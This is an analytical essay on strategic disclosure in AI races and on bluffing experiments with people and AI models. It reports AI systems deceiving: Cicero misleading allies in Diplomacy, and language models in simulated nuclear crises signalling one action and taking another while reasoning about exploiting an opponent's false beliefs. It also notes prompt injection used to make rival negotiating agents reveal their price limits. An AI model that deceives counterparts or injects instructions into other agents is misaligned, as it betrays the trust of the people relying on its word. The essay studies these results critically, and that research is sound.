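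Another simplification is the assumption that precautions always reduce performance. An AI system that ignores its instructions is dangerous and hard to sell, so some safety work also helps a company compete. The more this is true, the weaker the case for secrecy, because a laboratory that fears falling behind has less to gain by abandoning such work.

For negotiators, the most important omission from these models is the choice of what to reveal. The states either know each other's capabilities or they don't. Real governments can publish some results and withhold others, and rivals draw conclusions from what is missing.

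### When silence gives the answer away

Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) show in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* that merely being able to reveal the truth can hurt the side this ability was meant to help. In one example, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker doesn't know which. The attacker can launch a major attack, a minor one or none.

| Attacker's choice | Payoff to a strong defender | Payoff to a weak defender | Attacker's payoff against a strong defender | Attacker's payoff against a weak defender |
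|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 0 | −10 | −2 | 3 |
| Minor | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| None | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Without further information, the attacker's average payoff is 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from not attacking, so it makes a minor attack and the defender's payoff is 2.

Now the defender has an AI adviser that knows whether the defender is strong and can prove this publicly. If the defender is strong, the adviser will prove it, because the attacker will then stay away and the defender will get 3. The attacker knows this, so it takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. A weak defender therefore gets −10 whether or not its adviser speaks. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, even though the adviser is honest, competent and on the defender's side.

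The adviser could prevent this by promising in advance never to speak, but it would want to break the promise whenever the defender turned out to be strong. If something outside the adviser's control enforced its silence, the attacker would learn nothing from the silence, and the defender would again get a payoff of 2.

In another of their examples, the adviser speaks to the defender in private. The defender can guess which of two equally likely situations it is in or decline to guess. A wrong guess hurts the defender so much that it declines if uninformed. The attacker then responds with a mild move, and the defender gets a payoff of 3. An informed defender does better by guessing, whatever the attacker does. The attacker expects this and switches to a harsher move, which leaves the defender with 2. The defender is worse off because the attacker knows it is informed.

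Mattsson and colleagues also found that revealing part of the truth can be better for the defender than revealing all of it. In their example, a game has four equally likely situations, two favouring the defender and two the attacker. If the adviser tells both players everything, or nothing, the defender wins half the time on average. If it identifies each situation that favours the defender but gives one shared message for the other two, the defender wins three-quarters of the time.

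These small games prove that such outcomes are possible, not that they are common. But the same reasoning applies to a government that publishes verified AI results only while it is comfortably ahead. The first time it declines to publish, its rival can infer that the lead has shrunk. According to the race model, that may be the worst moment for the rival to find out. A fixed publication schedule or a ban on publishing would avoid that signal, provided the government could not abandon either policy when it became inconvenient.

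### Sharing knowledge in exchange for restraint

A leader can share its discoveries as well as information about its progress. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled a bargain in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They found that when the rewards for coming first are high, the rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

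Suppose the first side to build a transformative AI system gains 10 and the other loses 10. If the laggard stays out of the race, the leader gives it technology worth 5 to the laggard and loses 3 by doing so. If the laggard races, it wins with probability p. It also spends 2 on research, gains 4 from the ordinary uses of what it discovers, and causes accidents that reduce each side's payoff by 1.

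| | Bargain | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's payoff | 7 | 9 − 20p |
| Laggard's payoff | −5 | 20p − 9 |

The leader prefers the bargain to a race if the laggard's chance of winning, p, is at least 10%. Below that, the laggard is too weak for the leader to gain by sharing. The laggard prefers the bargain if p is at most 20%. High stakes make the leader willing to share. If the winner gained 1 and the loser lost 1, the leader would never give up 3 to avoid a race.

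A leader can more reliably keep a laggard out of the race by sharing technology than by paying cash. While the laggard stays out, the leader keeps advancing, so the laggard's chance of catching up falls. Once that chance drops below 10%, the leader has no reason to keep paying, and a laggard that foresees this will not accept the deal. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word.

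Stafford and Trager also found that neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly. In the example, a laggard might accept the technology and keep racing in secret. It would have to hide its discoveries, so it would lose the 4 it could have earned by using them openly. Its payoff would then be 20p − 8, which beats −5 only if p is above 15%. So even if the leader could not detect secret research at all, a bargain would still be possible when p is between 10% and 15%.

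The Non-Proliferation Treaty is one model for sharing a technology while limiting its military use. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained a right to share in civilian nuclear technology. The main danger is that civilian knowledge can help a country build a bomb. Matthew Fuhrmann argued in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes. Civilian and military uses of AI may be even harder to separate, since the same training methods can serve a medical model and a military one.

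The two sides must also roughly agree on p. If the leader puts it at 5% and the laggard at 30%, both prefer to race. Knowing their relative position can therefore make a bargain possible, but it can also make a close race more reckless if the bargain fails.

### Attacking on an uncertain estimate

A state that believes its rival is about to win may try to stop it by force. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, modelled a state that invests in nuclear weapons while another state watches with imperfect information about its progress. Unless the two reach a deal, the watching state waits until the weapon seems imminent and then attacks. Because chance affects both the programme's progress and what the watching state sees, the model produces weapons that take the watching state by surprise as well as wars against programmes that were not close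 to success.

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a state will attack if it sees more than a 10% chance that its rival is about to succeed. It currently puts the chance at 5%. Its intelligence agencies raise an alarm 80% of the time when the rival is close to success and 10% of the time when it is not. An alarm increases the state's estimate to 30%, so it attacks, but seven out of ten such attacks hit a rival that was not close. If the agencies cut the false alarm rate to 2%, only about a third of attacks are mistakes. In both cases, the agencies still miss a fifth of real breakthroughs.

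Better intelligence reduces mistaken wars once a programme is under way, but Bas and Coe found that it may also encourage states to start programmes. One possible reason is that a well-informed rival can wait, rather than attack at the first sign of work as a poorly informed one might. Starting a programme then becomes less dangerous, and a state can stop short of building a weapon or trade the programme for concessions. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* reports a similar warning about sabotage and advice to judge each policy by its likely effect on each potential proliferator.

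### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argued that a state would sabotage a rival's project if it saw the rival trying to dominate the world through AI, and that this prospect should discourage every state from trying. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from covert interference with a training run to physical attacks on data centres.

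The proposal depends on each side being able to see what the other is doing. In the earlier inspection example, deterring a cheat who stood to gain 10 from a breach and lose 4 if caught took a 71% chance of detection. Here, rivals would have to notice the project in time and also stop it. If they had an 80% chance of noticing it and an 80% chance of then stopping it, they would succeed only 64% of the time, so with the same payoffs the project would still be worth the risk to the side pursuing it.

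Jason Ross Arnold's main criticism in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is that rivals may struggle to observe each other's progress. A rival that could not see a better algorithm might miss a real bid for dominance, or attack a harmless project. A mistaken attack is at least as worrying as a missed threat, because the victim may retaliate.

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, which everyone would notice. MAIM requires a state to strike first, over research that its rival may consider legitimate, at a point the two have not agreed on. The sabotage might also only delay the project. A state that expected sabotage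 would have reason to disperse its chips, bury its data centres and hide its results, which would make its rival's next estimate of its progress less accurate.

Supporters of the proposal can fairly answer that deterrence does not require certainty. A government might hesitate to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project it had a 64% chance of losing, especially if sabotage could lead to war. States already spy on each other's laboratories and could attack them whether or not anyone endorses the idea. Agreed warnings and clear limits might make such attacks less likely. But a state that sees more of its rival's progress will also find more often that the rival is close behind, which is when states are least cautious in the race model.

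### What is safer to share

Knowledge of how to make a system safe affects a race differently from knowledge of who is ahead. Suppose a new method halves the performance that a state gives up for each unit of safety. Two equally capable states with η = 0.9 and m = 6 would then choose the following levels:

| Who has the method | Safety of its inventor | Safety of the other state | Risk of disaster |
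|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.37 | 0.37 | 63% |
| Only its inventor | 0.74 | 0.39 | 42% |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.74 | 26% |

Sharing the method reduces the inventor's average payoff by less than 1%, from 0.411 to 0.407. The inventor loses a slight advantage in the race but has less reason to fear a reckless winner. The other state's payoff nearly doubles.

This result can reverse when one state is ahead and chance doesn't affect the outcome. With a gap of 0.3, a leader that kept the method to itself would choose a safety level of 0.75. If it shared the method, the laggard would become a stronger competitor and the leader would choose only 0.67. So a leader has some reason to withhold safety methods that also make systems faster or cheaper to build, and a stronger reason to share methods that only improve safety.

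Accident reports also look safer to share than capability scores. The sender can use them to warn a rival away from a dangerous design, usually without revealing how close it is to its own next breakthrough. Washington and Beijing already have the incident channel for sending them.

It is harder to judge whether governments should reveal their relative position, because the effect depends on facts they may not know until they have revealed it. Both sides can relax if the gap is wide, but if it is narrow and the race is decisive, neither can take the information back. The case for revealing it is strongest as part of a bargain that already limits what both sides may do next, so that a state that finds its rival close behind has something to lose by racing.

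## Experiments on bluffing and trust, with people and with AI models

The theory in the earlier sections assumes that each party works out its best strategy and expects its rival to do the same. Experimenters can test this assumption by giving people or AI systems a model's payoffs and recording their choices. Diplomatic history is a poorer test, because a government's true type is rarely known and its threats usually come with troop movements or other signals.

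### Threats that should have no effect

Tingley and Walter (2011), in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, had students play a game about deterrence. A defender faced eight entrants, one at a time. Each entrant chose whether to challenge the defender, who, if challenged, either fought or backed down. One defender in three was strong and did better by fighting. A weak defender earned 160 points by backing down and 70 by fighting. Entrants could see how the defender had answered earlier challenges, but not whether the defender was strong or weak.

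The students played five rounds of this game without messages. In later rounds the defender told each entrant whether it would fight. Only that entrant saw the message, so a lie couldn't damage the defender's reputation with the others.

In equilibrium, weak defenders would fight early challengers to look strong, so early challengers stay out. Messages should have no effect, because every defender has a reason to threaten, but the students' behavior differed from this equilibrium.

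| Entrant's situation | Challenged without a threat | Challenged after a threat | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First entrant | 83% | 38% | Yes |
| Second entrant, defender not yet challenged | 100% | 52% | Yes |
| Second entrant, defender has already fought | 26% | 12% | No |
| Later entrant, defender has already backed down | 95% | 85% | No |

Threats revealed very little about the defender's type. Defenders sent them 91% of the time, so even if every strong defender sent one, a threat would have raised the chance that the defender was strong only from 33% to 37% (0.333/0.91). That change is too small to explain why challenges by first entrants fell by more than half.

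Defenders also became more likely to carry out their threats. Once they could send messages, defenders playing as weak types fought the first entrant 16 percentage points more often on average, although this result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

Both changes brought the students' play closer to the equilibrium. Without messages, most first entrants had challenged when the equilibrium was to stay out. Tingley and Walter suggest that some students didn't understand the game, and that a threat showed the entrant that the defender did. Some defenders may also have disliked breaking their word.

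The main comparisons are based on 16 entrants and 16 defenders. Everyone played without messages first, so practice might explain part of the difference. Tingley and Walter found that entrants' behavior had changed little over the earlier rounds, which makes this explanation less likely, but they did not run the experiment in the reverse order.

The deterrent effect disappeared after the second entrant, once entrants could judge the defender by its record. A threat from an unfamiliar government may therefore carry more weight than the theory predicts, but this may not apply to Washington and Beijing, which have watched each other for decades. *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, a companion experiment by Tingley and Walter, varied the number of entrants. Most subjects built reputations and benefited from doing so, but some did not respond to the incentives as the model predicted.

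### Costly signals that receivers ignore

A costly signal should work better than a free threat, but it works only if the receiver draws the conclusion the sender expects. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, ran three experiments on sunk costs, randomly assigning senders high or low resolve. Senders with high resolve were more likely to pay for the signal, as the theory predicts, but receivers did not give way as senders expected.

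In the earlier island example, a resolved government gained 9 more from deterring the rival than from fighting, and a fleet cost 4. If the rival would certainly challenge without a fleet there, sending one is worthwhile only if it has a better than 44% chance of deterring the rival. A government that assumes the rival will understand its signal may waste the money, and may mistake a rival that missed the signal for an unusually determined one.

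High sunk costs did make threats more credible in Quek's later survey. But respondents only rated a threat, while receivers in the earlier experiments had to decide whether to give something up. Quek also observes that policymakers rarely mention the logic of sunk costs when they send expensive signals.

In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon tested whether politicians read signals differently from students and the public. They studied 89 current and former members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Both the politicians and the Israeli public saw a country as more resolved when it made public threats or mobilised its military. But the politicians differed widely in how credible they found the same signal, and their general views on foreign policy explained these differences better than their military or political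 experience did.

In a game with a separating equilibrium, every receiver interprets the signal the same way. The Knesset results suggest that a sender also needs to know who will judge the signal. A signal designed to convince one set of officials may fail after an election, even if the sender's type and costs stay the same.

Time pressure may also affect how well signals work. LEVYNA, a Czech research laboratory, reported three studies with more than 2,200 participants on costly signals of commitment to a group. Under time pressure, these signals distinguished cooperative people from selfish ones more clearly. The studies concerned loyalty within a group, so they are only indirect evidence about rival governments.

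### Cicero and the game of Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, write down their moves and reveal them all at once. Promises are not binding, and a player usually needs allies to win. In 2022 Meta announced Cicero, an AI system that combined a language model with a separate program for planning moves. Meta entered it in an online league without telling the other players that it was an AI. Over 40 games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

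Meta designed Cicero to be largely honest. The planning program chose moves for Cicero and its partner, and the language model wrote messages to match. But Cicero could change its plan after making a promise, and it sometimes misled an ally from the start. Peter Park and colleagues described one such game in *AI Deception* (2024). Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to move against England, then offered England its protection.

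Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen more games between Cicero and people for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). They found that Cicero outplayed people through better strategy and was still limited at deceiving and persuading them, so deception does not seem to be why it won.

### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

Newer language models can negotiate and plan without a separate program. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

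On every turn, each model assessed its opponent and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action, called a signal, and chose an actual one, which could be different. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each option a score from −95 to 1,000 to measure escalation, but the models saw only descriptions of the options. He counted a signal as honest if the action's score was within 50 points of the signal's.

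| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched the signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action went further than the signal | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action stopped short of the signal | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Opponents rated its recent signals highly credible | 51% | 52% | 21% |
| Opponents rated its recent signals not credible | 8% | 9% | 21% |
| Opponents rated its resolve highly credible | 46% | 51% | 26% |
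| Opponents rated its resolve not credible | 3% | 5% | 20% |

Payne reports an overall match of about 70%, though the three rates average closer to 66%. Opponents noticed that Gemini was less reliable, but they rated Claude's and GPT-5.2's recent signals almost equally, even though Claude more often went further than it had announced and GPT-5.2 more often stopped short. That difference would matter to a government because underestimating a rival's next move may be much more dangerous than overestimating it.

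### Whether Claude built trust in order to break it

Claude's honesty depended on how far the crisis had escalated. Its actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels, which include conventional war and the first nuclear warnings. At middle levels it went further than its signals 70% of the time, and at high levels 60%. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust while the stakes were low and exploiting it later.

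His measure of honesty partly explains this pattern. Low-level options are close together on his scale, so a model could announce a border incursion (50 points), launch deep air and missile strikes (90) and still count as honest. Options higher up are usually at least 75 points apart, so a one-step difference between announcement and action counts as a mismatch.

He also grouped the turns by the action Claude took. If a model picked both its signals and its actions at random from "high" and "low", half of its high actions would follow a low signal, and none could fall below its signal. The model would seem to exceed its signals whenever the stakes rose, without any plan to do so. This effect of the grouping can't explain why Claude's actions so rarely differed from its signals at low levels, but it weakens the evidence that Claude changed its strategy at high ones.

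According to Payne's appendix, each model saw its opponent's signal only after both had acted, so a false signal couldn't mislead the opponent about that turn. It could affect later turns by changing the sender's reputation, but a mismatch between signal and action does not by itself show that the sender intended this. Another passage in the appendix describes the signals as a way to communicate within a turn, which does not fit this account.

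Payne's most dramatic example has a similar weakness. After 18 turns in which it often did less than it threatened, GPT-5.2 announced a campaign of nuclear strikes (725 points) and chose exactly that action. One of the simulation's random accidents then raised the action to all-out nuclear war (1,000 points). GPT-5.2's final signal was true, though its past restraint did mislead Gemini, which had expected only conventional war.

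The models' written reasoning provides more direct evidence of intent. Gemini called its reputation for unpredictability "a tool, not just a trait". After an accidental escalation, Claude noted that its opponent might see it as part of a plan, and considered using this as cover for a deliberate threat. These passages show that the models could reason about another player's false beliefs, but not that the reasoning caused their actions, since a language model can write a justification that had little influence on its choice.

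### Deadlines and the last move

In games against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Its average action rose from 78 points to 200. Opponents rated its resolve highly credible 43% of the time without a deadline and 67% with one, but they still failed to predict some of its most important moves.

GPT-5.2's increased aggression fits the theory of reputation. A player with many turns ahead may hold back to preserve its options, but on the last turn it has no future options to protect. Sartori's mechanism for keeping threats honest also fails on the last turn. The weak defenders in Tingley and Walter's game should likewise care less about their reputations as fewer entrants remain, but this should lead them to back down rather than become more aggressive.

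If GPT-5.2's six wins fell at random among its 12 games, it would lose all four games without a deadline about 3% of the time. This suggests that deadlines may matter, but Payne could have noticed many other patterns in 21 games. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without. In one, the side with more territory at the end won everything. In another, the models were told that defeat would destroy their government and that they must consider "all options".

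These instructions also matter for interpreting the most alarming results. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. But the rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further, and several scenarios included warnings that backing down would encourage other challengers, so escalating without conceding was a reasonable way to try to win.

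Payne also told the models what kind of leader they were playing. One was "unpredictable" and "cunning", so Gemini's remarks about using its unpredictability partly repeat its instructions. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and that the three still behaved differently. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it does not show how often any of them would bluff or escalate without such a role.

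### AI negotiators and advisers

Larger experiments have also found differences between models. In 2025, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 decisions from models playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. According to Payne, Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this lowered their scores, and Claude was more flexible.

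For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents that bargained with each other. Over more than 100,000 negotiations, warm agents tended to get better results, and dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share. Some entrants used prompt injection, writing messages that the other side's AI may treat as new instructions. If an agent can be tricked into revealing its lowest acceptable price, its owner is in much the same position as Japan in 1921, when American codebreakers read the instructions Tokyo sent to its naval negotiators. The difference is that the agent gives the limit away during the negotiation itself.

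An AI model can influence a negotiation just by advising one side. Benjamin Jensen and colleagues gave seven models 400 foreign policy scenarios in their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025). Alibaba's Qwen2, the smallest Llama model tested and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended escalation more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models also often gave less aggressive advice to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Two governments that consulted the same model might therefore receive different advice about the same dispute.

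Payne cites a 2024 experiment in which Max Lamparth and colleagues compared AI models with national security specialists in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were more aggressive than the specialists and reacted strongly to small changes in the scenario. They also failed to represent realistic differences between opponents, which is a serious weakness in an adviser who must estimate a rival's type.

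### What carries over to real talks

Students risk a few dollars and AI models have nothing at stake, while a minister may risk a career or a war. Higher stakes could make people more careful, but crises also bring fatigue, fear and pressure from colleagues, which could make them less so. Tingley and Walter expect leaders to vary in skill much as students do. Governments can partly make up for a less skilled leader with advisers and time to prepare, which the students lacked.

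The human experiments are most useful as tests of mechanisms. If some people respond to a free threat or overlook an expensive signal in a simple game with clear rules, a negotiator should not assume that a foreign government will read every signal correctly. The percentages should not be applied to diplomacy, for example by expecting a threat from Beijing to cut the chance of an American challenge from 83% to 38%.

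For AI models, even the direction of a result may change. Claude Sonnet 4 was nine months old when Payne published, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Training can change how readily a model bluffs or backs down, and so can a different prompt. Payne's rankings will probably become outdated sooner than his advice to test a model both with and without deadlines.

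The documented uses of AI in diplomacy are more modest than these experiments. The US State Department gives its staff a chatbot, StateChat, to help them translate, summarise and draft documents. In 2020 United Nations mediators used software from Remesh to question hundreds of Yemenis online and sort their answers, and they later held similar consultations in Libya. The Pentagon has also funded research at the Center for Strategic and International Studies on whether language models could help draft peace agreements.

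In each of these cases people still decide what to offer, but a summary can affect their decision. If a chatbot shortens "we would find it difficult to accept" to "we will not accept", a minister may think the other side has set a firm limit when it meant to leave room for negotiation. An embassy can reduce that risk by having someone who knows the language check important passages against the original.
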